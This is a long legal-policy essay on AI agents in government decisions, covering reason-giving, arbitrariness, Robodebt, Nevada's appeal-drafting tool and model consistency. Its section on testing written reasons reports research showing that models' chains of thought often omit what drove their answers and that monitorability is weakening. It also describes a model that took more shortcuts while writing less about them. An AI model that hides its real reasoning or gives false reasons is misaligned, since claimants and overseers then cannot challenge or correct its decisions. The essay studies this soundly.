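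A duty of neutrality is reasonable for a chatbot that explains policy to the public, but a narrower rule would be easier to defend. It could forbid government models from favouring a party or candidate and require vendors to publish their instructions on contested subjects. For an agent that decides claims, neutrality between opinions does little to prevent unequal treatment, since the agent can be neutral about politics and still understate women's illnesses. A neutrality duty might also discourage vendors from correcting such bias. If a vendor reweighted its training data as Amsterdam did, a hostile official could call the correction an ideological judgment. The vendor's best defence under the memo would be that it had told the agency exactly what it changed.

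## Giving reasons

The tenant learned of her neighbour's payment by chance. The city's letter gave no reason for refusing her, so she couldn't tell from it that the two cases were alike. If the city had written that it counted a $400 deposit on March 3 as income, she could have compared the files and known what to send in reply.

### What reasons are for

Reasons help a person decide whether to appeal and what to argue. A tenant, for example, needs a fact she can dispute. "Your income was too high" is little use to her if she can't tell what the city counted as income.

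Reasons also let a court check the decision. A judge needs to know the legal ground as well as the fact, because in this case the scheme's rules may not let the city count a one-off deposit at all. English judges accept quite short reasons, as long as the reader can see how the official settled the main points in dispute.

Having to write reasons can discipline a decision-maker. A caseworker who tries to explain why a loan from a sister is income may find that she can't, and pay the claim. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If the city says that deposits from relatives count as income, it commits itself to treating other claimants' deposits from relatives the same way.

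Finally, a reason shows respect, as a hearing does, because it treats the tenant as someone who can follow an argument and answer it.

A false reason can defeat all of this. Suppose the agent refused her because it took some payments to a betting site as a sign of dishonesty, but its letter gives the deposit as the reason. She will spend her appeal proving that the deposit was a loan, and the judge will review a ground that played no part in the outcome. If the agent wrote the letter after settling the result, having to write it did not make the decision more careful. She may still feel respected, but only because she doesn't know the stated reason is false.

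### Lazar on who is owed an explanation

These purposes mostly concern the tenant, the official and the court. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that those who govern owe explanations mainly to the whole political community. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects and choices when they can't do the same to you. Even when power achieves good results, it threatens people's freedom, equality and ability to govern themselves. The powerful must therefore also follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation. Citizens can't tell whether either condition is met if officials decide in secret, so officials must be able to explain their decisions in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow.

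Lazar gives the example of a town whose computer secretly picks 100 residents at random to enforce the litter laws and keeps no record of its choice. When one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper, she can't show that she has any authority over you. Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give her that authority.

This argument gives only limited support to the tenant's claim to a proper letter. Lazar requires officials to be able to explain their decisions if asked, but not to explain every one, and he thinks an explanation of the whole system may be enough. So the city could publish the agent's instructions, its data sources and the name of the official in charge, and go on sending one-line letters. Lazar also thinks that a person who got the right outcome often has no complaint of her own about how officials reached it. The tenant's claim needs a different basis, such as Kate Vredenburgh's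 argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations to speak up for themselves. Lazar regards her argument as compatible with his.

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that no one can explain over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that the drug case differs because trials can verify the drug, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. An agency can test an AI agent on old files, though the "correct" answers in those files come from past officials. But a state that faces penalties for overpaying people has different interests from the tenant. Lazar's reply therefore seems right in her case, but it would be weaker in a scheme with good testing and no such penalties.

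The duty Lazar describes applies to companies only where they govern people and the stakes are high, so it probably doesn't apply to a charity that makes a few small gifts.

### Grounds given at the time

American courts enforce reason-giving against federal agencies partly by judging a decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made it. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, saying that earlier court rulings about fiduciaries forbade it. The Supreme Court disagreed with that reading of the rulings. The commission's lawyers also defended the order as a product of its expertise, but the Court refused to consider that ground because the commission hadn't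 relied on it when it decided.

The commission then reached the same result with better reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. Someone who wins under *Chenery* may therefore gain only a better-explained refusal. The rule is still sensible, because Congress gave the agency, not its lawyers, the power to decide, and a person can't challenge a ground that nobody has mentioned.

In the European Union, Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights includes an obligation on the administration to give reasons for its decisions. It binds the EU's own institutions, while national law governs most of what a city does. Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 2*, a chapter written with lawyers from several other countries, test the rules on an imaginary Ms Tramp, who wants a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program advises against it, and the authority refuses her without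 giving any further reason. Its officials offer human reasons only once she has sued. Legal systems treat those late reasons differently:

- EU courts would probably reject them, because people need reasons in order to decide whether to sue.
- Chinese courts would not accept a human justification for a decision that AI had made alone.
- A Dutch court could overlook the missing reasons if their absence had not put her at a disadvantage.
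- Italian courts may accept an explanatory note, but could still annul the decision, especially if the note differs from what led the software to refuse.
- German law lets an authority supply missing reasons later, but only the true ones.

The German rule suits AI best. Germany does not currently allow full automation of discretionary decisions, but the chapter considers what would happen if it did. The authority would have to find out why the software refused Ms Tramp and tell the court. If the software was too opaque for anyone to find out, the court would bar the authority from using it for the new decision.

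*Chenery* deals less well with this problem. It stops lawyers from later adding reasons that a clerk's one-line letter left out. An agent's letter need not leave any out, because the agent can write three pages with six separate grounds in a few seconds. All six would be in the letter on the day of the refusal, so the city would satisfy a rule about timing even if none of them had produced the result.

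American judges occasionally ask whether an official's stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back the Commerce Department's plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The department said it wanted the data to help enforce voting rights, but the Court found that this reason "seems to have been contrived". Such rulings are rare, and since *United States v. Morgan* (1941) courts have generally refused to question officials about their private thinking. It's unclear whether that protection would cover an AI agent's logs. There seems little reason why it should, since an agent won't become less candid with colleagues for fear of a court hearing.

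### The French rule on algorithms that rewrite themselves

In 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let government agencies make more decisions by algorithm alone, but it set conditions. An agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it was applied to her. The Council concluded that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

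Taken literally, this might permit a language model, because developers fix the model's internal settings during training and reading the tenant's file doesn't change them. But an agent may also keep notes from past cases. If it writes a note in March that deposits from relatives are usually income and applies it in April, it has revised its own rules in the sense the Council seems to have had in mind. The office would then have to approve such notes or switch off that kind of memory. A vendor that replaces the model creates a similar problem, because the rules change outside the office's control.

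The duty to explain is harder for an agent to meet than the ban on self-revision. Zußner and Wang list what a French office must provide on request, including the data it used, how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, and the settings and weights that applied to the person. An office that uses a points formula can print these on one page. A language model has billions of weights, and the tenant would learn nothing from a short list of them. Publishing the software wouldn't solve this. The chapter's German contributors doubt that complex code would help either the claimant or the judge, although an Italian court once ruled against an authority that described its algorithm but withheld the source code.

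### What private firms must explain

Private actors have no general duty to give reasons, but the law requires some of them to. Since the 1970s, American lenders that refuse credit have had to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the regulation, a lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that the refusal followed its internal policies, even if it used a complicated model. If a bank's agent refused to lend the tenant $500 for her rent, it would have to give her more specific reasons than the city's agent did, at least if she asked.

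In Europe a similar duty applies well beyond lending. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because a credit agency's software rated them a poor risk. The EU's Court of Justice held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula is not enough, but the explanation could set out how far different data would have changed the result. If a company wants to protect trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

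The word "actually" makes this a duty to give true reasons, and it applies to both companies and public bodies. In the EU, the tenant could probably use it against the charity too, if the charity's agent refused her without human involvement and the refusal affected her seriously enough. Private actors therefore cannot always withhold their reasons.

Public bodies must still give reasons in some cases where private actors need not. The European right applies only to automated decisions, so the applicant would lose it if the charity's trustees read her form and refused her themselves. A city with a duty to give reasons must give them whether a clerk or an AI agent made the decision. American credit law requires lenders to give reasons, but most landlords and grant-makers have no equivalent duty.

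The larger difference is in what the reasons must show. An American lender has to name the main factors behind a refusal but doesn't have to explain how they counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender also doesn't have to show that length of residence is a good basis for refusing a loan, provided that using it isn't illegal discrimination. Private explanations mostly serve to inform people, whereas a city must also have a lawful ground for its refusal, and a court may cancel the refusal if it has none. A lender that breaks the notice rules may owe the applicant damages, but it doesn't have to reconsider the loan.

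### Testing whether written reasons are true

All these rules assume that somebody knows the reasons for the decision, but a language model's fluent explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

Many models write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An office could store this text and treat it as the agent's real reasons. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and they commonly test it by planting a hint:

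1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint such as a note that a professor favours answer C.
3. They pick out the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They check how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

A city could run the same test on its agent. Suppose it takes 400 old files that the agent approved and adds to each a former landlord's remark that the applicant was difficult, which is irrelevant under the scheme's rules. The agent refuses 48 of them. When the city reruns the files without the remark, the agent refuses 8 because of random variation, so the remark probably caused about 40 of the refusals. If only 10 of the agent's explanations mention the remark, the explanations are faithful about a quarter of the time. This example is invented,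 but the early results were not much better.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions arranged so that the right answer was always A. The models began to favour A, but only one of the 426 explanations the researchers checked mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that reason at length before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in the prompt 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now long out of date.

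Hint tests can understate how useful written reasoning is, because a model can copy an answer without working it out. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that took some effort to use, and the reasoning then nearly always revealed them. An agent adding up six months of bank transfers similarly has to work through the problem. A quick impression that a claimant is dishonest is more like the professor's note, and it's also the kind of influence the claimant most needs to know about.

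Newer tests use a second model as the reader. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies six of them to 12 models. The second model sees the reasoning but not the final answer, and must determine, for example, whether stored information about a user influenced the advice. An agency whose agent keeps notes on claimants would want to know much the same thing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as dependent on a chain of five conditions, all of which must hold.

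Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that by late 2026 many of the properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour in leading models were weakening, some faster than the institute expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found that as models' basic training improves, they get better at working through problems without writing down their reasoning (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). A more capable agent may therefore leave a less complete record of its reasoning.

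Training can also make the record less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote about taking shortcuts. The model wrote about them less, but it took more of them without mentioning it. A vendor could easily repeat this mistake with benefit letters. If it rewards an agent for refusals that nobody appeals, the agent may learn to write reasons that people accept, whether or not those reasons led to the refusals.

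### Are officials' reasons more faithful?

People fail similar tests. In a 1977 article, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

Legal training doesn't seem to stop people from giving reasons that omit what influenced their decisions. In a study published in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied the strength of a precedent and a legally irrelevant factor, how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The defendant's character strongly affected the judges' decisions, while the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

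These experiments used different tasks, so it's hard to say whether people or models give less faithful reasons. Government did at least have this problem before AI. Lazar has a partial answer for both people and models. He thinks an institution's explanation doesn't depend on anyone's private thoughts, because it can set out which procedure officials followed, what evidence they used, what rationale they gave, and whether the person who decided had authority to do so. An agent's log can supply much of this.

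But a log can't show whether the tenant would have got the money without the deposit, which is what she most wants to know. It shows only that the agent opened her bank statement. The city can test the deposit's effect by running the file again with the deposit removed, which is easier with an agent than with a clerk, because the clerk would remember the first reading. If the agent refuses her in nine runs out of ten with the deposit and in only one out of ten without it, the deposit was decisive.

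A rerun requires the city to keep the exact version of the model, which a vendor may want to retire. It can also mislead when two facts matter only in combination, and it can't show that the deposit was a lawful ground. Still, it would give the tenant better evidence than the agent's own explanation or a clerk's recollection, and it would help a city comply with the German rule on true reasons or the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling.

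### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada's employment department has bought a tool that drafts the reasons officials give for their decisions. When a worker appeals against a decision on unemployment benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. The tool, which Google runs, reviews the hearing and the documents, checks Nevada law and drafts the ruling. The referee can sign the draft or change it.

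Later reporting casts some doubt on the department's account of its progress. In an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation claimed to have cut decision times by up to 75%. But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* described a tool that was still weeks from launch after accuracy problems. In tests on old appeals, it had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The department's director said his staff had fixed both faults. A later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, says the tool is now in use, claimants can't opt out, and it's unclear whether the department will tell them about it.

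The time savings depend on the case. Officials told the newspaper that the tool takes about five minutes and the human review another 10 to 30. A referee working alone takes between 10 minutes and several hours. A ruling that would take a referee three hours alone would therefore take about half an hour with the tool, while the simplest rulings could take longer than before.

Google's contract requires state workers to judge the tool's decision correct in nine cases out of ten. This mainly tests outcomes, and a draft can reach the right outcome for a bad reason. A tool that only just meets the standard would also produce 100 wrong decisions in every 1,000 appeals, which referees would have to catch. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) cites a warning that a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so a false finding of fact that the referee misses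 might survive an appeal to the court.

Pasquale accepts automated decisions in simple, low-stakes matters, such as ticketing a driver filmed running a red light. In many other cases, he wants a person to work out the reasons in response to the claimant's arguments. He rejects the comparison between a language model and a law clerk who drafts for a judge, partly because the model only predicts the next word. That objection is weak, because a correct finding is just as useful to a claimant whoever drafted it. His worry about rubber-stamping is more serious. A referee may discover while writing a ruling that the evidence doesn't support it, but would have to search a finished draft for the same flaw.

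Pasquale discusses the law professor Adam Samaha's idea of "thoughtfulness audits" to check whether officials have really thought about a case. Samaha himself doubts they would work well, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify. Nevada could more simply have referees record the outcome they would choose and their main reason before they see the draft. This would take a few minutes, since they have just heard the witnesses. The department could then count how often referees changed their minds after reading the draft, and check whether they were right to.

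### Non-existent judgments in Bombay

An Indian tax case shows what can happen when nobody checks the reasons. KMG Wires declared an income of about 31 million rupees for one year, but the tax office assessed its income at 279 million. Most of the difference came from loans from the company's directors. To justify its calculation, the office cited three court decisions that did not exist.

The Bombay High Court cancelled the assessment in October 2025. TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the order, which also records more ordinary failures. The office had added about 22 million rupees because a supplier had supposedly not answered its questions, although the supplier had sent about 100 pages, including a reply and supporting documents. The office had also never warned the company about the much larger addition for the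 loans or shown how it reached the figure.

News reports, such as ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws*, described the citations as AI-generated. That is likely, since language models are known to invent cases, but the court did not make that finding. The judges said that the tax office had to show where the cited decisions came from, and warned that anyone deciding a case must verify AI output before relying on it.

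The tax office issued a correction for the false citations two weeks before the ruling and maintained that the addition was right on the merits. The court still cancelled the assessment, without deciding whether the tax was due, much as an American court might have done under *Chenery*.

Invented judgments are among the easier false reasons to catch, because anyone with a legal database can look them up. If the office had cited three real judgments that had nothing to do with how it reached the figure, a database search would not have shown the company that the reasons were false. The court told the office to start again with a proper notice, a personal hearing and a reasoned order. The office must also give the company at least seven days' notice of any judgment it plans to rely on, which is enough time to check that the judgment exists.

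## Decisions that are not arbitrary

The city could hear the tenant out, treat her exactly as it treated her neighbour, give her its true reason, and still refuse her on a ground that makes no sense. The duty to avoid arbitrary decisions is meant to prevent this. "Arbitrary" has at least four meanings in law, and courts test for them in different ways:

| Meaning | Example from the tenant's case | Main legal test |
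|---|---|---|
| Without legal basis | The scheme doesn't let the city count loans as income, but the city does so anyway | Ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers" |
| On irrelevant grounds | The agent marks her down for quitting her last job, which the scheme doesn't ask about | *State Farm* in the United States, *Wednesbury* in England |
| Without a rational link to the evidence | The agent sees one $400 deposit and concludes that she earns $400 every month | *State Farm* and *Wednesbury* |
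| Inconsistent between like cases | The agent would have paid her if it had read the same file an hour later | A duty to explain the difference in the United States, *Wednesbury* in England |

To apply the ultra vires test, a judge reads the statute and asks whether it allows what the public body did. In 1921 an English court stopped Fulham's council from running a laundry, however good it was, because Parliament had only let the council provide wash-houses where people did their own washing.

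In *Wednesbury* (1947), a cinema challenged a council that let it open on Sundays only if it kept out children under 15. The Court of Appeal upheld the condition. It said a council must consider what is relevant under the statute and ignore what isn't, and that a court may also cancel a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. One of its examples was sacking a teacher for having red hair. Few decisions are that bad, so claimants more often win by showing that the council considered the wrong things.

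*State Farm* (1983) is more demanding. The US road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. It dropped the requirement in 1981 because carmakers planned to fit mostly automatic belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under the Court's test, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to attribute to expertise. The test applies to federal agencies, and many state courts review state and local bodies similarly.

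Private actors mostly escape these tests, though English law makes an exception for some contracts. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an employer refused a death payment to the widow of an engineer who had vanished from his ship, because it thought he had probably killed himself. The UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three to two. It held that an employer with this kind of contractual discretion must consider the relevant matters and reach a rational conclusion, much as a council must under *Wednesbury*. The charity had promised the tenant nothing, so she could do little if it refused her because a trustee disliked her handwriting.

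### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had no legal basis, and its debts had no rational link to the evidence. Australia pays most working-age benefits fortnightly and reduces each payment based on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with the tax office's annual totals and asked them to explain any mismatch. If a person could not supply details, the department spread her annual income evenly over the year and treated the result as what she had earned each fortnight.

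Suppose a student earns $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 16. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, which is simpler than the real rules:

1. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she was entitled to every payment and owes nothing.
2. Her income for the year was $13,000, which averages $500 over 26 fortnights.
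3. Earnings of $500 would have cut each payment by half of $400, or $200.
4. Over 16 fortnights, the system therefore finds a debt of $3,200.

Averaging could also miss real overpayments. Under the same rule, someone who claimed all year and hid earnings of $1,000 in each of five fortnights would owe $2,250, but averaging would put the debt at only $1,200. Michigan's MiDAS made the same mistake with quarterly wages. Averaging over a year is worse, because more people start or stop work within a year than within a quarter. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, noted in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

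The law required the department to use people's actual income in each fortnight, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government was claiming the money, so it should have had to prove the debt. In practice, recipients had to disprove it with old payslips. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a person who had worked in a café that had since closed might have no way to get those payslips.

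The Law Society Journal reports that by Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It collected about A$751 million of this, partly by using private debt collectors and taking tax refunds. Some recipients went without food, and some killed themselves.

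Government lawyers warned officials in 2014 that averaging did not fit the statute. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Members of a review tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the department neither appealed those rulings nor changed its method. It stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

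The formula was so simple that an AI agent might well have done better. An agent can write to a thousand employers and read a thousand payslips at little cost, and officials had stopped doing this work because they wanted to save money. But if officials had told the agent to average people's incomes, it would probably have done so, unless someone had built it to check its instructions against the statute. Even then, officials might have ignored its advice, as they ignored their lawyers' advice.

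The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by the prime minister, Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). She found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed his colleagues to be misled about whether it needed new legislation. Morrison rejected that finding. Holmes recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can check them. Publishing Robodebt's rules would have exposed the fault quickly, because anyone who has had a casual job could see it.

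### The second settlement and the 2026 law

The victims' first class action settled for $112 million, on top of refunds and cancelled debts, and a court approved the settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission then obtained important evidence that the victims' lawyers had not seen. In 2024 Nathan Knox and another claimant asked to appeal against the settlement, arguing that it was no longer fair. The government agreed to pay another $548.5 million without admitting liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The court approved the deal on June 23, 2026.

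Of that sum, $475 million is compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share and that the scheme cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total. That is more than all the debts the scheme raised. The lawyers proposed giving $71.25 million of the compensation to the company that funded the case, which would leave an average of about $3,200 for each claimant.

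Payments will vary widely around that average. The notice proposed a fixed payment of $750 to $1,750 for most people who had repaid a false debt. People can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 available for personal injury. Close relatives made ill by a death to which a debt contributed can also ask for one. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected date of the first individual payments, so someone who received a false notice in 2016 may wait 12 years.

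Many of the claimants still receive benefits, which the benefits office could have cut by counting the compensation as income. A law that received royal assent on September 18, 2026 prevents this. According to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), the law excludes the money from income tests for social security and veterans' payments, and from rules that let the government recover its spending from a person's compensation. The Department of Social Services says in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* that an income tax exemption will follow by mid-2027.

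Another Australian law shows how little the ultra vires test can protect people. For more than 30 years, officials had used a different unlawful method called income apportionment. When a person's pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, officials spread her wages evenly across its days instead of checking when she had earned them. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 45, 2025-26* estimates that this could have affected $4.4 billion of debts owed by more than 3 million people. In December 2025 Parliament retrospectively declared the method valid and set up a scheme to pay people it had affected. The Act expressly does not validate Robodebt's averaging (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

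Parliament's distinction is sensible, since spreading two weeks' wages over two weeks takes much less guesswork than spreading a year's wages over a year. However, a test of the evidence gives people more lasting protection than a test of legal basis, because a legislature can supply a missing legal basis decades later but cannot make $500 a fortnight the true income of a student who earned nothing.

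### Rules written by language models

People wrote the one bad rule behind Robodebt, but the US government has considered letting language models draft thousands of rules. In the summer of 2025, the Washington Post obtained a proposal by DOGE, the cost-cutting office that President Trump had set up that January, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. According to the proposal, this would save 93% of the staff hours involved. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment, or 200 seconds for 20,000 comments.

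The Department of Transportation's plan became public in early 2026. Senior officials wanted Google's Gemini to draft proposed rules in minutes or even seconds. According to ProPublica, the department's top lawyer told staff that the rules only needed to be "good enough."

The DOGE plan seems to have come to little. In November 2025 the head of the federal personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. Jordan Ascher and John Lewis of Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the expected mass repeals had not appeared, though officials still hoped to speed up rule-making with AI. DOGE's former lawyer has since written that agencies still need people to do substantial work after using the AI tools. The Environmental Protection Agency has announced a more modest use, sorting public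 comments under human supervision.

Ascher and Lewis use the extreme case, in which a model chooses a policy, justifies it and answers the comments while an official merely signs, to work out what the law requires. They make several arguments:

- Language models make the kinds of mistakes that *State Farm* forbids. A model that loses track of a long record may ignore an important aspect of the problem, and one that invents a fact contradicts the evidence.
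- Agencies that base rules on mathematical models already have to explain their assumptions and defend their methods. An agency that uses a language model should likewise explain how it chose the model, what it told the model to do, and how it checked the results.
- Congress expected agencies to think problems through. An official who spends 12 minutes on a proposal has not done this, and the reasons published with it may be as contrived as those in the census case.
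- Agencies must consider significant comments, and an appeals court has warned them against relying on badly skewed staff summaries. A model's summary could be skewed too.
- An official with strong opinions can still change her mind, but an agency could instruct a model never to question the policy it is defending.

The argument about mistakes gets weaker as models improve. Models can now take in far longer records than they could a few years ago, and a good one may miss fewer comments than a tired official. The argument about methods should last longer, because even an excellent model's output depends on its instructions. If officials tell a model to justify repealing a rule on truck brakes, it will probably find a way, and a court needs to see that instruction to judge how much weight the justification deserves.

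Arvind Salem argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* that an agency that follows a model's recommendation cannot know whether it has relied on a factor that Congress ruled out, because nobody can see exactly what the model considered. Salem gives the example of the Arkansas software that set disabled people's home care, which cut an amputee's hours because the patient had no "foot problems".

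Salem's larger worry is about training data. Agencies mostly buy their models, and the contracts often keep the data secret. Much of the data comes from forums and social media, where racist remarks are common. Salem concludes that an agency using such a model would in some respect be considering race. This conclusion seems too quick, since officials have read racist remarks too. The remarks matter only if they affect the result, which an office can test for individual claims by altering files and comparing the results.

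Salem's worry is harder to dismiss for regulations, because an agency writes each rule only once and has no similar files to compare. The agency could still rerun parts of the process, for example by removing every comment from small trucking firms and asking the model to draft the rule and its explanation again. If nothing changed, those comments probably carried no weight, and the agency would have to explain why they deserved none.

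Judges rarely question whether the reasons officials give are their real ones, even though an official may have secretly weighed costs under a statute that forbids it. Salem doubts they should be as lenient with AI, because agencies cannot avoid human weakness but can choose not to use a model. Officials also take an oath, and the law protects them if they report wrongdoing. These differences are a good reason to require more of an agency that uses a model, but not to forbid its use, since an agency that rejects a more accurate tool may also ignore evidence.

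### The same question asked twice

A court can read a regulation and decide whether it makes sense, but a single refusal doesn't show whether an agent would refuse the same person again. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models answer consistently, using 500 questions drawn from real court cases. Each question described two parties, the facts and the arguments on both sides, and asked who should win. They put each question to each model several times with its "temperature" set to zero, so that it would always choose the most likely next word.

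Claude 3.5 changed the winner on about a tenth of the questions, GPT-4o on more than two-fifths and Gemini 1.5 on about half. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all randomness, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change a close choice between two words, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

These were hard questions, and *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that lawyers would also disagree about many such questions and that more than one answer may be legally sound. That is a better excuse for two models giving different answers than for one model giving different answers to the same question. Most of a welfare agent's cases are also easier than appeal court cases, so its answers would probably change less often, though no one should assume this without testing it.

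Rewording a question can change a model's answer as much as repeating it can. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether ordinary words in legal texts covered particular situations, and varied the format of the question. The models' conclusions sometimes changed completely, and they matched people's judgments only weakly or moderately. If a city used such a model, two applicants with the same facts might get different results because one writes better.

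Newer models have done better on at least one task. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 a car accident case whose outcome depended on which state's law applied. GPT-5 followed the law every time, while 61 US federal judges given the same case in an earlier experiment followed it about half the time. This is one case with a fairly clear answer, so it doesn't contradict the results on hard questions. A model this strict may also apply a rule where an official would sensibly bend it.

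People often decide similar cases very differently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The two judges' cases may have differed somewhat, but in a 1974 experiment, researchers sent the same 20 files to 50 federal judges in and around New York and asked what sentence each would give. For one man convicted of extortionate lending, the answers ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

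These figures are not directly comparable with the models', because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme count a question as unstable if the model ever changes its answer. A question on which a model favours the landlord in 18 runs out of 20 counts as unstable, even though two runs picked at random would disagree only about 19% of the time. If the two Miami judges had heard the same applicants, they would have disagreed about at least 83% of them. Measured by how often two decisions disagree, a model that looks very unstable may still be much more consistent than an asylum court.

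An agent's inconsistency is much easier to prove, though. The tenant's lawyer could ask the city to run her file 20 times. If the agent paid her in 9 runs and refused her in 11, chance decided her claim, and the city would struggle to defend the refusal under *State Farm* or any similar test. Replying that its clerks are no more consistent would be a weak excuse, because checking the agent takes minutes. A sensible rule would require the city to run each file several times before deciding and to pass it to an official whenever the answers differ.

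### When every agency uses the same model

Consistency alone is not enough, since Robodebt was perfectly consistent. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman go further and argue that, in hiring and lending, consistency is often what does the harm:

1. When applicants complain that a private decision is arbitrary, they usually mean that it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. An employer who hires only people with purple shoelaces will miss good workers.
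2. Nobody has a duty to others to pursue her own aims efficiently.
3. A single arbitrary rejection therefore wrongs nobody, unless it also discriminates or breaks a promise.
4. If most employers use the same system, the same person loses nearly every chance of a job.
5. Shutting a person out of an important part of life needs a justification, and an arbitrary system has none. Even a rational system may not have a good enough one.

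Premise 2 is plausible for an employer but false for a city. The money isn't the city's own, and the aims of the hardship scheme come from a statute that exists partly for people like the tenant. If the city pursues those aims badly, it fails her as well as itself. Creel and Hellman allow for this, because their argument concerns decisions for which nobody has laid down specific criteria. Their argument therefore explains rather well why the charity's odd refusal may wrong no one, while the same refusal from the city wrongs the tenant.

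Premise 4 also applies to governments. Suppose a million people each apply to four agencies, for rent support, food aid, a heating grant and help with school meals, and each agency wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the errors are independent, about six people will be refused all four. If the agencies share a model that misreads the same applicants' files every time, 50,000 people will be. The total number of errors is 200,000 in both cases, and each agency can truthfully report that it is 95% accurate.

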